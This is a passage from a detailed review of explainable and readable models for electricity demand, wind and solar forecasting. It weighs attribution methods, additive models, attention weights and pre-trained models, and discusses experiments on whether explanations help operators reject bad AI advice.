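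A high score does not mean that an explanation is right. If a program displayed "temperature: +1,000 MW" for every forecast, the average change would be zero and the reliability would be 1. Some of the most stable scores in the study came from general measures of statistical dependence, which do not explain individual forecasts. Sengupta and colleagues intend their score to be used alongside tests of faithfulness.

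Nanduri and colleagues report nearly perfect fidelity and stability in their abstract, but in the paper itself they describe the SHAP values of their building-energy network as highly sensitive to small input changes. An operator who relied on the abstract when buying the software could get explanations that changed with every small revision of the weather forecast.

Different methods may also disagree about the same model. *XALIGN* (2026) compares two versions of SHAP with LIME, using data that include German credit records, and finds cases in which they differ on the size or even the direction of an input's effect. It recommends investigating such disagreements, which may arise, for example, because the model had little data in that range. An engineer has time to investigate, but for a control-room operator who has to start a plant by 10:00, conflicting explanations may only add another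 problem to resolve.

### Checking wind-turbine models against physics

Explanations can be checked better for wind power models than for demand models, because physics predicts roughly how each input should affect a turbine's output. The power in the wind is proportional to air density and to the cube of wind speed, and manufacturers publish a curve of output against wind speed for each turbine. In *An XAI framework for robust and transparent data-driven wind turbine power curve models*, Letzgus and Müller (2023) corrected this curve for air density and turbulence and used it as a baseline. They calculated Shapley attributions for the baseline and for trained models, then measured the correlation between the two sets. The models estimated output from measured wind, though operators can also use such models with weather forecasts.

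The researchers used two years of data from four 2 MW turbines at one site. They trained models on periods from two weeks to a year and tested them on the following year. For training periods of up to three months, a model's error on held-back data from the same period was a poor predictor of its error over the test year (correlation 0.26). Agreement with the physics baseline was a better predictor (correlation −0.63), and models closer to the physics tended to have lower errors. The amount of training data may explain part of this second correlation, since training on three months of data rather than two weeks would tend to improve both agreement and accuracy.

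Even with a full year of training data, models with similar errors had learned different relationships. Among the neural networks, the random starting weights alone caused large differences. In his earlier paper, *XAI for Transparent Wind Turbine Power Curve Models*, Letzgus found that the largest network had the lowest test error but agreed least with the physics. Agreement with the physics ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 across models. An engineer who chose by test error alone would have picked a network with some physically implausible behaviour.

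For one turbine, Letzgus and Müller changed how they trained the large network and raised its agreement with the baseline from about 0.90 to as much as 0.965. In some cases the error rose by less than 2%. They use low agreement as a reason to reject a model, but they do not recommend maximising agreement, because the baseline is a simplification and a model may be right to depart from it.

They also tested the attributions against a known loss by altering the data to include the power lost when a turbine does not face directly into the wind. Using the average of the training data as the starting point, which is the usual choice, gave attributions of the wrong size. Using typical conditions for the same wind speed and a correctly aligned turbine gave attributions much closer to the known loss.

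*Investigating Black-Box Model for Wind Power Forecasting Using Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations Algorithm* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a similar aim but no physics baseline. It adapts LIME to wind forecasts and uses it to build an index of how far a model's training inputs can be trusted. The index is meant to identify risky models before operators schedule plants on their forecasts. The paper examines models across different accuracies, forecast horizons and seasons, and reports that the approach reduced errors at a wind farm in China. The index is a tool for choosing models and inputs, so a good score would not show that a particular day's forecast is reliable.

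### Debugging a model or advising on one forecast

The evidence for explanations is strongest when engineers use them to debug a model. Engineers can look at thousands of forecasts, retrain the model and test a suspicion on new data, so a misleading attribution may only waste some of their time. Southam and colleagues describe a demand-forecasting study by van Zyl and colleagues in which SHAP ranked the inputs inaccurately but still helped identify some that made the forecasts worse. Removing irrelevant inputs improved accuracy, and engineers can check that improvement without trusting the ranking.

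To check explanations, Khan and colleagues recommend comparing at least two measures of importance, retraining on different periods, removing or grouping redundant inputs, and looking at seasons or sky conditions separately. In Porto, the average attribution for low cloud was 0.45 kW in winter and 0.26 kW in summer, a difference that a single yearly figure would not show.

Much less evidence supports using attributions as advice on a single forecast. In the wind study, SHAP and LIME ranked only about 68% to 74% of input pairs in the same order as the reference, which was itself imperfect. Letzgus and Müller suggest trusting an attribution more when the model's error is small, but an operator cannot know the error in tomorrow's forecast before deciding whether to start a plant.

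A faithful attribution also cannot reveal a mistake in the weather forecast, as the Winter Storm Fern example showed. The same problem affects solar power forecasts when the weather forecast misses clouds. In hours that turned out overcast, one of the Porto models forecast 1.65 kW too much on average.

Operators can get a more dependable answer by changing related inputs together and running the model again. If both thermometers read three degrees colder, all three of the invented models would raise their forecasts by 600 MW. The operator could use that figure without knowing which thermometer the model relies on, if the training data included evenings that cold.

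## Forecasting models built to be readable

Staff who can read a forecasting model directly don't need a separate explanation of it, or a test of whether that explanation is faithful. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use readable models wherever mistakes have serious consequences, instead of adding explanations to black boxes. Most of her examples come from criminal justice and medicine, but one comes from an electricity grid.

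### Rudin's argument

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box in every case, people could use the explanation instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. This applies most directly to methods like LIME, which fit a simple model to imitate the black box. A SHAP attribution of 2,500 MW for temperature can be a correct average of the model's outputs, but it leaves out how temperature combines with the other inputs. Rudin would call such figures "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

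She also disputes that black boxes are more accurate. She finds that simple and complex models usually perform about equally well on tables of meaningful quantities, such as temperature and past demand. Her grid example is a project to predict equipment failures in New York City, using cable records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how they were collected, and the most accurate models in the end were short and readable.

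Her other premises concern how people use the output. People often know something that is missing from the data, but they cannot tell how much to adjust a black box's result to account for it. When a prediction is wrong, they also have to troubleshoot both the black box and the explanation method.

Rudin concludes that a readable model is worth the extra expert time and computing it takes to build. She had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) doubts that one is ever necessary.

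The claim about accuracy matters most to a grid operator, who might reasonably accept an opaque model if it made much better forecasts. It is also the claim most open to challenge, because some grid data are not tables of meaningful quantities. A single pixel of a satellite image, for example, means little on its own. Khan and colleagues describe convolutional networks that extract cloud patterns from satellite and sky-camera images, and graph networks that forecast many neighbouring solar plants at once. They consider deep networks strongest on such data, but see a much less clear advantage for a single site with hourly tables. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images, but thinks developers can make even these networks partly readable.

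A utility could also use a neural network only to estimate cloud cover from images, and a readable model to convert that estimate into megawatts. Staff could not see how the network recognised the clouds, but they could check its estimate against the next image.

### Demand as a sum of curves

Demand forecasts mostly use tables, and the best-known readable model for them is the generalised additive model, or GAM. It gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

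forecast = *c* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *c* is a constant and each *f* is a curve that a program fits to past data. The temperature curve might be steep in the cold, flat in mild weather and steep again in the heat. Linear regression would fit one straight line to the whole range.

Researchers in France, some of them at the utility EDF, have applied these models to national demand for years. *Hierarchical transfer learning with applications for electricity load forecasting* (2021) uses the previous day's demand, the previous week's demand, a long-term trend, the time of year and the temperature. It fits a separate model for each half-hour of the day in each of 12 regions and in the country as a whole, which makes 624 models. Somebody interested in national demand at 18:00 needs to read only one of them. *Online Hierarchical Forecasting for Power Consumption Data* (2020)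 also includes a smoothed temperature. Buildings cool slowly, so this evening's demand depends partly on how cold recent days have been.

An additive version of the 34,000 MW forecast for 18:00 tomorrow might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Term | Contribution (MW) |
|---|---|
| Average demand at 18:00 | 28,000 |
| Time of year: mid-January | +1,200 |
| Working day | +1,800 |
| Temperature: −3°C | +2,600 |
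| Yesterday's demand: above normal | +400 |
| **Forecast** | **34,000** |

Suppose the control-room operator learns that the cold front is missing from the weather input and that −8°C is more likely. The temperature curve gives +4,300 MW at −8°C, so the forecast rises by 1,700 MW to 35,700 MW, close to the operator's estimate of 36,000 MW. Staff could get a similar answer from a black-box model by rerunning it with the lower temperature.

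The additive model helps more when the operator learns something that no input represents. If half the region's schools and offices will close, the operator can halve the working-day term, which lowers the forecast by 900 MW. A black-box model may accept only "working day" or "holiday", so its users would have to run both cases and halve the difference.

The operator still has to know to check the table for double counting. On the second day of the closures, yesterday's demand will already be low. If the term for yesterday's demand has dropped from +400 to −300 MW, the model has already lowered the forecast by 700 MW, and subtracting another 900 MW would probably be too much.

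### Corrections at MISO and in Henan

*Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (Triebe, Passow and colleagues, 2025) describes an additive model designed for control-room operators at MISO, where two of the researchers work. The model adds up a trend, repeating seasonal patterns, holiday effects, a temperature effect and the influence of the past 15 days of demand. The researchers suggest that during the first pandemic lockdowns, an operator could have changed the weekly pattern and left the temperature effect alone, because people had stopped commuting but still heated and cooled buildings.

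The system can also forecast more than 100 individual grid nodes in one utility's area and add up the results. After a hurricane, an operator could set each disconnected node's forecast to zero. Without node forecasts, the operator would have to estimate each node's share of the total from past data. In the study, that method had an average error of 7.79 MW per node, compared with 0.38 MW for forecasting the nodes directly.

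Triebe and colleagues claim that operators can adjust these forecasts with "unprecedented confidence and accuracy". They tested the forecasts' accuracy but not whether operators corrected them well, and they use the lockdown and the hurricane only as illustrations.

*Interactive Generalized Additive Model and Its Applications in Electric Load Forecasting* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that lets experts at customers of the Chinese company Alibaba change the model's curves. An expert selects part of a curve and requires it to rise, fall, bend upwards or bend downwards. The program then refits the whole model to meet that requirement. Experts can also click to double the weight of past days that resemble a coming heatwave.

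The researchers tested the model on summer demand in Henan province, where the average surface temperature passed 40°C on 14 July 2022. The temperature curves of three other additive models stopped rising above about 39°C, although hotter weather was still increasing demand. The new model's curve kept rising, even before any expert edits, because it consists of straight segments that continue beyond the data. Its error on 14 July was 7.2%, compared with 7.4%, 8.1% and 9.4% for the others. This is weak evidence that the new model is more accurate, because it covers only one day and the smallest gap was 0.2 percentage points.

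The visible curve may be more useful than the small gain in accuracy. An engineer who sees it flatten at 39°C can ask whether demand stops rising there or the model has too little data. The program shades the chart to show how much data it has at each temperature. This shading would have been useful before Winter Storm Elliott, when temperatures fell outside the range of PJM's training data. However, experts can impose the wrong shape on the curve. Yang and colleagues note that demand rises more slowly above about 41°C because nearly every air conditioner is already running, so a rule that made the curve ever steeper would eventually forecast too much demand.

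Refitting also changes the other curves, so it is better left to forecasting staff who have time to test the result. A control-room operator who has to start a plant by 10:00 would do better to change one term for one day. According to Yang and colleagues, several Chinese provinces use the tool.

### Small networks, trends and seasons

A neural additive model keeps the sum but uses a small neural network to learn each curve. Staff can plot the temperature network's output from −20 to 40°C. Because temperature is its only input, the plot shows everything the network does over that range, and staff don't have to read its weights. *Interpretable Short-Term Load Forecasting via Multi-Scale Temporal Decomposition* (2024) adds a breakdown of demand over time to this design and reports better accuracy than the rival methods tested on data from Belgium and Australia.

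Other models split a forecast into a trend and repeating seasons. The model for MISO uses connected straight lines for the trend and sums of waves for the seasons:

season(*t*) = Σₖ [*a*ₖ cos(2π*kt*/*P*) + *b*ₖ sin(2π*kt*/*P*)]

where *P* is the length of the cycle, such as a day, a week or a year, and the model fits the sizes of the waves, *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ. The result is a smooth pattern that staff can plot and compare with past weeks.

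Splitting a forecast into parts does not always make it readable. N-HITS, a neural network, adds up several series, some changing slowly and others quickly. An operator could see that the slow series was high, but cold weather, a holiday or growing demand could each be the reason. One part of the MISO model, the network for past demand, has a similar weakness. It takes 15 days of hourly data, or 360 values, and produces a single contribution for each forecast hour. The operator can see that recent demand lowered the forecast by, say, 500 MW, but not which of the 360 values were responsible.

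### When terms interact

A plain additive model assumes that each input has the same effect regardless of the other inputs' values. In the table above, a working day adds 1,800 MW at any temperature. Triebe and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong if demand responds to temperature differently on weekdays and at weekends. The usual remedy is to add a term that depends on two inputs together.

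A term that pairs temperature with day type is easy to read, since staff can draw one temperature curve for working days and another for weekends. But the Henan model's 18 inputs form 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 possible pairs. If temperature appeared in ten of the terms, an operator who expected a colder evening would have to correct all ten, and it would be easier to run the model again, as with a black box. Rudin cites research that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, which suggests a practical limit on how many terms a control-room screen should show.

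The French researchers avoid part of the problem by fitting a separate model for each half-hour. Every curve can then change with the time of day without adding terms to any single forecast.

Even a short additive model can mislead people about causes. If two inputs carry the same information, like the two thermometers in the earlier example, one of the curves may have a shape that makes no physical sense.

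### Attention weights

The Temporal Fusion Transformer, or TFT, is a neural network whose developers offer a partial view of its workings. It takes in fixed facts about a site, inputs known in advance such as weather forecasts, and past observations. One layer selects among the input variables, a recurrent layer then reads the data in time order, and an attention layer combines information from different hours. For each forecast hour, the attention layer gives every earlier hour *i* a score *s*ᵢ, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to average the vectors *v*ᵢ that represent those hours:

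αᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

output = Σᵢ αᵢ*v*ᵢ

Researchers plot the weights αᵢ to show which hours the network used, but an hour's effect also depends on the vector the network multiplies by its weight. Suppose a chart shows a weight of 0.8 for yesterday evening and 0.2 for the same evening last week. To simplify, let each vector be a single number in megawatts, 0 for yesterday and 5,000 for last week. Yesterday then contributes 0.8 × 0 = 0 MW, despite having four times the weight, and last week contributes 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000 MW.

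The weights are also positive and add up to one, so they cannot show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast, or by how many megawatts. In the TFT, the recurrent layer mixes the hours together before attention begins, so a high weight on 18:00 yesterday may reflect information from earlier that day. Later layers can change the result again. Khan and colleagues therefore treat the weights as useful for inspection but not as a measure of an input's effect. Rudin shows the same problem with images, where maps of the areas a network focused on were nearly identical for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".

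Arabzadeh and Frank class attention weights, like SHAP, as post-hoc explanations, so a grid operator that bought a TFT would still have a black box. It might also lose some accuracy. *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) found that an ordinary transformer outperformed the TFT on demand data from a German transmission region, local feeders and individual customers.

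### What readability costs in accuracy

The most useful recent comparison covers French national demand from January 2024 to June 2026. Drobac, Brégère and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Time Series Dynamics with Sliding-Window Signatures for Online Forecasting*, forecast it two days ahead with five models:

| Model | Average error (MW) | Average error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, fixed | 1,111 | 2.16 |
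| Additive model, updated as data arrive | 939 | 1.85 |
| SigAdapt, a linear model of recent movements in demand and temperature | 845 | 1.66 |
| TiDE, a neural network trained on French data | 883 | 1.72 |
| Chronos-2, a pre-trained network | 1,256 | 2.45 |

The fixed additive model's error was 228 MW (about 26%) larger than TiDE's. Updating the model with a Kalman filter, which adjusts its terms in response to recent errors, reduced the gap to 56 MW (about 6%). If demand on cold days had repeatedly exceeded the forecast, the filter might multiply the temperature term by 1.1, raising it from +2,600 MW to +2,860 MW, and an operator could still read the result.

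The comparison is a little unfair to the neural network, because the researchers did not update TiDE during the test. In an earlier French study, *Automated Spatio-Temporal Weather Modeling for Load Forecasting* (2024), a neural network did worse than an updated additive model when it was not updated, but beat both that model and RTE's own forecast when it was. The 56 MW may therefore understate the accuracy lost by choosing a readable model. All the models in the newer test also used the measured temperature instead of a forecast, so errors in daily use would be larger.

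SigAdapt had the lowest error, although its lead over TiDE was not statistically significant. Drobac and colleagues describe its linear model as "compact and interpretable", but few operators would agree. Its inputs are mathematical summaries, called signatures, of how time, demand and temperature moved together over a period. By the paper's formula, each period produces 1,218 of these inputs, and each forecast combines six periods, so each forecast uses more than 7,300 coefficients. Operators could inspect all of them without finding one that corresponds to a question they would ask. SigAdapt's results show that a linear model can match a neural network on French demand, but not that a model operators can understand would do as well.

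Results elsewhere depend on which models researchers compare. Across MISO's 37 utilities, the additive model of Triebe and colleagues had an average error of 78 MW, compared with 109 MW for XGBoost. After scaling for the difficulty of each utility's demand, their errors were almost equal, at 0.58 and 0.59. The study did not include a deep neural network. In the Karlsruhe researchers' earlier test on the German region, a plain linear regression had about twice the error of a transformer, a gap of roughly 290 MW. The regression could fit only straight-line relationships, so it was a weak example of a readable model. At the Porto solar plant, linear regression came within one percentage point of the neural network.

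These results partly support Rudin. A good readable model can forecast demand almost as accurately as a neural network, but somebody has to choose its inputs carefully and keep it up to date. Average errors are also a poor guide to accuracy on the cold evenings when a bad forecast does most harm. A difference of 56 MW is small beside PJM's 9,000 MW miss during Elliott. A readable model that helped staff correct even one such miss could be worth its higher average error, but none of these studies measured whether readable models help staff do this.

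Rudin proposes that governments forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Grid operators could easily follow the weaker rule, because many already run several forecasts side by side. Adding an updated additive model would show them how much accuracy they would lose by using it in their own region, including on extreme days.

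### Pre-trained models

Interest is also growing in models that are harder to read. A pre-trained time-series model, or foundation model, is a large network trained on data from many fields. *FETS Benchmark* (2026) explains that these models are attractive because they can often forecast a new series without any training on it, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. A utility with a new solar plant or thousands of local feeders would not need years of data or a specialist for each one.

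The evidence on pre-trained models is mixed so far. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) compared four pre-trained models with four trained for the task, and Chronos-2, a pre-trained model, forecast the next day's demand most accurately overall. TimesNet, a conventionally trained network, held up better when the weather inputs were very uncertain. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (2026) found that pre-trained models used without further training had errors of 7.7% to more than 14% for solar, wind and demand, which it judged far too high for grid operations.

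For French demand, Chronos-2's error was 145 MW higher than even the fixed additive model's, though it received fewer calendar inputs than the others. In the German region, it was the best model for forecasts two to six hours ahead, but it made large errors around holidays. It forecast too much demand for Good Friday 2024, and Hertel and colleagues suggest this was because the previous public holiday had fallen on a Saturday and had hardly changed demand. Adding inputs for long weekends and school holidays reduced its average error to 180 MW, which was still higher than that of the networks trained on the region's data. With an additive model, staff could have looked up the holiday term before Easter and corrected it.

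Chronos-2 saves little computing time for an operator with one large region. Hertel and colleagues estimate that retraining a transformer every month and forecasting every hour takes 2 hours and 21 minutes of computing a year, compared with 11 minutes for Chronos-2. For 200 local feeders, Chronos-2 takes longer, at 27 hours compared with 19. The larger saving is probably in staff time, because nobody has to build and maintain a model.

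That saving could leave the operator with fewer people who understand the forecast. Staff who build an additive model learn which years of data it covers and how it treats holidays, but those who use a pre-trained model may not know what data its developers used. They therefore cannot easily check whether tomorrow's cold is outside the range of that data. They can change the inputs or fine-tune the model, but they cannot halve a working-day term as they could in an additive model.

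## Experiments on people who work with AI advice

Explanations can make operators trust forecasts more without improving their decisions, although supporters of explainable forecasting often claim they do both. Explanations help if people follow more of the good forecasts or reject more of the bad ones, but they may do more harm than good if people follow every forecast, good or bad, more readily. Testing the model alone cannot show which of these happens, so researchers have to compare the decisions people make with and without explanations.

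### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Automation bias is one cause of over-reliance. To measure both, researchers give people a mix of good and bad advice and count how often they follow each. In this invented test, control-room operators see 100 forecasts, of which 80 are good enough to act on and 20 are bad:

| | Good forecasts followed (of 80) | Bad forecasts followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
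|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 | 8 | 72 |
| With explanations | 72 | 14 | 78 |

Explanations raise agreement with the forecasts from 68% to 86%, and right decisions from 72% to 78%. Under-reliance falls from 25% (20 of 80 good forecasts) to 10% (8 of 80), but over-reliance rises from 40% (8 of 20 bad forecasts) to 70% (14 of 20). Whether the explanations help overall depends on the cost of each error. In the earlier invented example, starting an unneeded plant cost $200,000 and failing to start a needed one cost $4 million. At those costs, following 12 more good forecasts saves $2.4 million, while following six more bad ones costs $24 million.

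Some researchers also ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, and for a final answer afterwards. They can then calculate two rates:

switching to correct advice = (wrong first answers changed to match correct advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by correct advice)

keeping a correct answer = (correct first answers kept despite wrong advice) / (all correct first answers followed by wrong advice)

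A low first rate indicates under-reliance, and a low second rate indicates over-reliance.

Forecasts are numbers, and operators can settle on a figure between their own estimate and the model's. The usual measure for this is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

An operator who expects 36,000 MW, sees a forecast of 34,000 MW and settles on 34,500 MW has moved 1,500 MW of the 2,000 MW difference towards the forecast, giving it a weight of 0.75. If the operator's trust were calibrated, this weight would be high when the model is reliable and low when it is not. An explanation that raised the weight by the same amount whether or not the model was reliable would increase reliance without improving calibration.

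### A usability test at TenneT

Published tests with real grid operators are scarce. The closest took place at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) evaluated GridOptions, a program that recommends how to reconfigure the grid when it predicts overloaded lines in the next 24 hours. The program presents several options with evidence for and against each, and the operator chooses one.

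All eight senior operators who use GridOptions took part, one at a time, in the control room. They worked through 11 small tasks. Four operators needed no help, the other four asked for some, and nobody failed. The average trust score was 69 out of 100. Three operators, two of them chosen because they had done especially well, also rated the workload, which averaged 0 out of 100. The test session was quiet, which probably contributed to the low score.

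Viebahn and colleagues argue that presenting evidence for and against several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, make the same claim. The TenneT test could not confirm this claim because the test included no bad recommendations and did not compare GridOptions with another display. Viebahn and colleagues suggest adding weaker recommendations to future tests. Even a complete test would provide little direct evidence about demand forecasts, because GridOptions advises on switching lines.

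Both papers come from AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic. The project's progress summary to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring trust and workload, but gives no results from participants. Grid operators have to look to other kinds of work for evidence on whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

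### Heatmaps in a factory and a clinic

Researchers had observed over-reliance on automation in many fields before explanations became a popular remedy. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) cites Wagner and colleagues, who suggest that people may over-rely on a machine because they assume it knows something they don't. For example, an operator might defer to a low demand forecast because they believe the model has newer weather data.

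Early experiments on explanations did not reliably show how professionals would respond. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports that most used laypeople or oversimplified tasks, and that those with experts did not isolate the effect of the explanation. The researchers therefore ran two experiments with professionals. In the first, 48 Siemens factory workers each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. In the second, 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions.

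All participants saw the same scores from an AI model. Half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced each score. The heatmap was the only difference between the two groups.

| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
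| Wrong advice rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for images with a defect or lesion and one for images without. Heatmaps raised it by 7.7 percentage points for the factory workers and 4.7 points for the radiologists. The 95% margins of error are about 4.3 and 3.5 points, so both improvements are unlikely to be due to chance.

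The factory workers followed more of the correct advice and rejected more of the wrong advice, as supporters of explanations would hope. The radiologists also followed more of the correct advice but rejected less of the wrong advice. Their overall accuracy still improved because they had previously rejected a lot of correct advice.

One likely reason for the difference is that the factory workers could check the heatmap immediately by comparing the highlighted spot with the same spot in a picture of a faultless product, shown beside each image. The radiologists had no such picture of the patient's healthy lungs. A control-room operator who sees "temperature: +2,500 MW" is closer to the radiologists' position. A similar past day, like those PJM's staff can look up, would give the operator something to compare with the forecast, though no two days match as closely as two circuit boards.

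Power plant operators also valued explanations they could check. Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, in *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, built a dashboard for a neural network that detects unusual conditions at the Boxberg coal plant in Germany. In September 2023 they interviewed five of the plant's operators for about 15 minutes each and asked them to rate parts of the dashboard from 0 to 4. The operators gave the highest ratings to a chart of how much each sensor contributed to the alert, because they could use it to decide where to send a colleague to look for the fault.

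Those ratings show what the operators liked, but the interviews did not measure whether the chart helped them recognise false alerts. The chart's main benefit may also not carry over to demand forecasts, because an engineer can go and listen to a coal mill but cannot inspect demand that has not happened yet.

### Dashboards and chat for drone security

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) compared two ways of presenting the same explanations. Fifty-seven people with some experience of AI judged 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, six of which the AI had got wrong. The researchers also mixed up the AI's confidence scores so that participants could not just accept the confident alerts and reject the others.

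One group saw only the AI's verdicts. A second had a dashboard with SHAP attributions, partial dependence plots, examples of what would have changed the verdict, and a tool for trying other inputs. A third could ask a language model about the same material in ordinary English. These are the group averages:

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
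| Switching to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Keeping a correct answer | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy. However, someone who accepted all 20 alerts without reading them would have been right 70% of the time, compared with 74% for the dashboard group and 71% for the chat group. The group without explanations did worse because it rejected many correct alerts.

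Participants with explanations were much less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI contradicted them. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign of over-reliance, especially in the chat group. The other averages suggest a smaller problem. If each decision was a simple yes or no, let *a* be the number of correct alerts that a typical participant accepted and *b* the number of wrong ones. For the dashboard group,

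*a* + *b* = 0.86 × 20 = 17.2

*a* + (6 − *b*) = 0.74 × 20 = 14.8

so *a* is 13.0 and *b* is 4.2. The same calculation gives 10.6 and 4.2 for the group without explanations, and 13.0 and 4.8 for the chat group. On this reading, people with either display accepted about 2.4 more of the correct alerts than people without explanations. Those with the dashboard accepted no more of the wrong alerts, and those with the chat accepted slightly more.

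Both results can be true, because the rate for keeping a correct answer covers only the wrong alerts that a participant had first judged correctly. Each person had at most six such alerts, which makes the rate erratic. The statistical tests also compared all three groups at once, so they do not show whether the chat and dashboard groups differed from each other. For the reliance measures, the tests gave surprisingly strong results for 57 people whose scores varied so much. This could happen if the analysis treated several decisions by one person as independent, so the differences may be less certain than they look.

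Participants rated the two displays almost equally, with trust averaging 4.23 for the chat and 4.20 for the dashboard. A grid operator that used a trust questionnaire to choose between them would have missed the difference in how people behaved.

In all three experiments, with factory workers, radiologists and drone alerts, explanations led people to follow more of the correct advice. The factory workers also rejected more of the wrong advice, but the radiologists and the chat group rejected less of it, and the dashboard group probably rejected about the same amount.

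### Seeing the situation as well as the advice

An operator can also judge advice by comparing it with the situation, without an explanation of the model. Srivastava and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, each with 90 laypeople. Participants decided ten times whether to land a probe on Mars. They studied six charts of the planned landing, made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and made a final decision. Some participants also saw the conditions beforehand, including the positions of dust storms.

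The AI was always right in the first experiment but only 60% accurate in the second, where it failed in one kind of weather. Participants who had seen the conditions were less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong (*p* = 0.0006). Among those who had also answered questions about the conditions, agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%, which is still high, and they reported more mental effort.

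Srivastava and colleagues present this as a benefit of showing information in the right order, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of order. The comparison group never saw the conditions, so it could not learn in which weather the AI tended to be wrong. The other participants also learned whether the AI rated the conditions as risky, and that rating was always right. The extra information may therefore explain the whole effect.

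The result is still useful for forecasting, because staff can recognise some conditions in which a model may fail, such as weather colder than any in its training data.

Advice can also draw attention away from the situation. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested an assistant in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. The 47 participants handled three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. Everyone had written procedures on screen, and one group also had a box that named the fault's cause and recommended a response. Eye tracking showed that this group concentrated more on the recommendations than on the procedures.

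People with the assistant reacted faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and had fewer alarms. Both groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant. According to the paper's abstract, the assistant improved awareness of the situation, but in the detailed results the group that used it had lower awareness and worse overall performance. The performance result is hard to interpret because the paper at one point defines overall performance by recovery time, and the assistant's users had shorter recovery times.

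There are other reasons for caution. The reported group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48 instead of 47. Abbas and colleagues converted the measurements to a scale from 0 to 1, which hides how large the differences were in practice. They treated the AI's recommendations as ideal, so participants had no bad advice to catch. Because no group received recommendations without the stated cause, the experiment tests the assistant as a whole rather than the explanation alone.

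As one safeguard, the assistant recommends an exact control setting only if the setting falls within a range calculated by a second model, and otherwise shows only the range. A similar safeguard could be useful for forecasts. If the 34,000 MW figure fell outside the range suggested by similar past days, the display could show the operator only that range.

### Rare failures, time pressure and shared responsibility

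The AI was wrong about 30% of the time in the drone experiment and 40% of the time in the second Mars experiment. Demand forecasts fail much less often. PJM had one large miss in the first 23 days of December 2022, and at that rate a trial would need about 460 days to observe 20 large misses. Researchers who wanted a quicker answer would have to insert bad forecasts in a simulator.

Rare failures probably make over-reliance worse. After a month of good forecasts, an operator has less reason to check the next one than someone who has just caught two wrong alerts. The experiments may therefore underestimate how often operators would accept a bad forecast. Average accuracy is also a misleading measure of success when failures are rare. If 98 forecasts in 100 are good, a display that made operators follow all of them would produce 98% right decisions, even though operators would accept every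 bad forecast.

Grid staff have advantages over laypeople faced with an unfamiliar task such as landing a probe on Mars. They know how demand behaves, and they learn the next day whether a forecast was right. But expertise does not reliably prevent over-reliance. The radiologists were also experts, and they rejected fewer wrong scores when they had heatmaps.

The time available also varies. The factory workers spent about five seconds on each image, with or without a heatmap, so an explanation that people can take in at a glance need not slow them down. The Mars experiments had no time limit. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, asked TenneT's operators to think aloud in two sessions and found that time pressure rises as real time approaches, while uncertainty about the forecast falls. Operators therefore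 have the most time to study a forecast a day ahead, when it is also most uncertain. During a rush of alarms, they may not be able to use an explanation. In the chemical plant simulation, participants found it harder to follow the assistant's recommendations precisely once a second critical alarm had started.

These experiments also measured individual decisions, whereas control-room operators work in teams. At Boxberg, four or five operators monitor the unit together, and control-room and field staff discuss unusual readings at the same screens. One colleague might notice an error another missed, or each might assume the other had checked. Researchers would have to test whole shifts to find out which happens more often.

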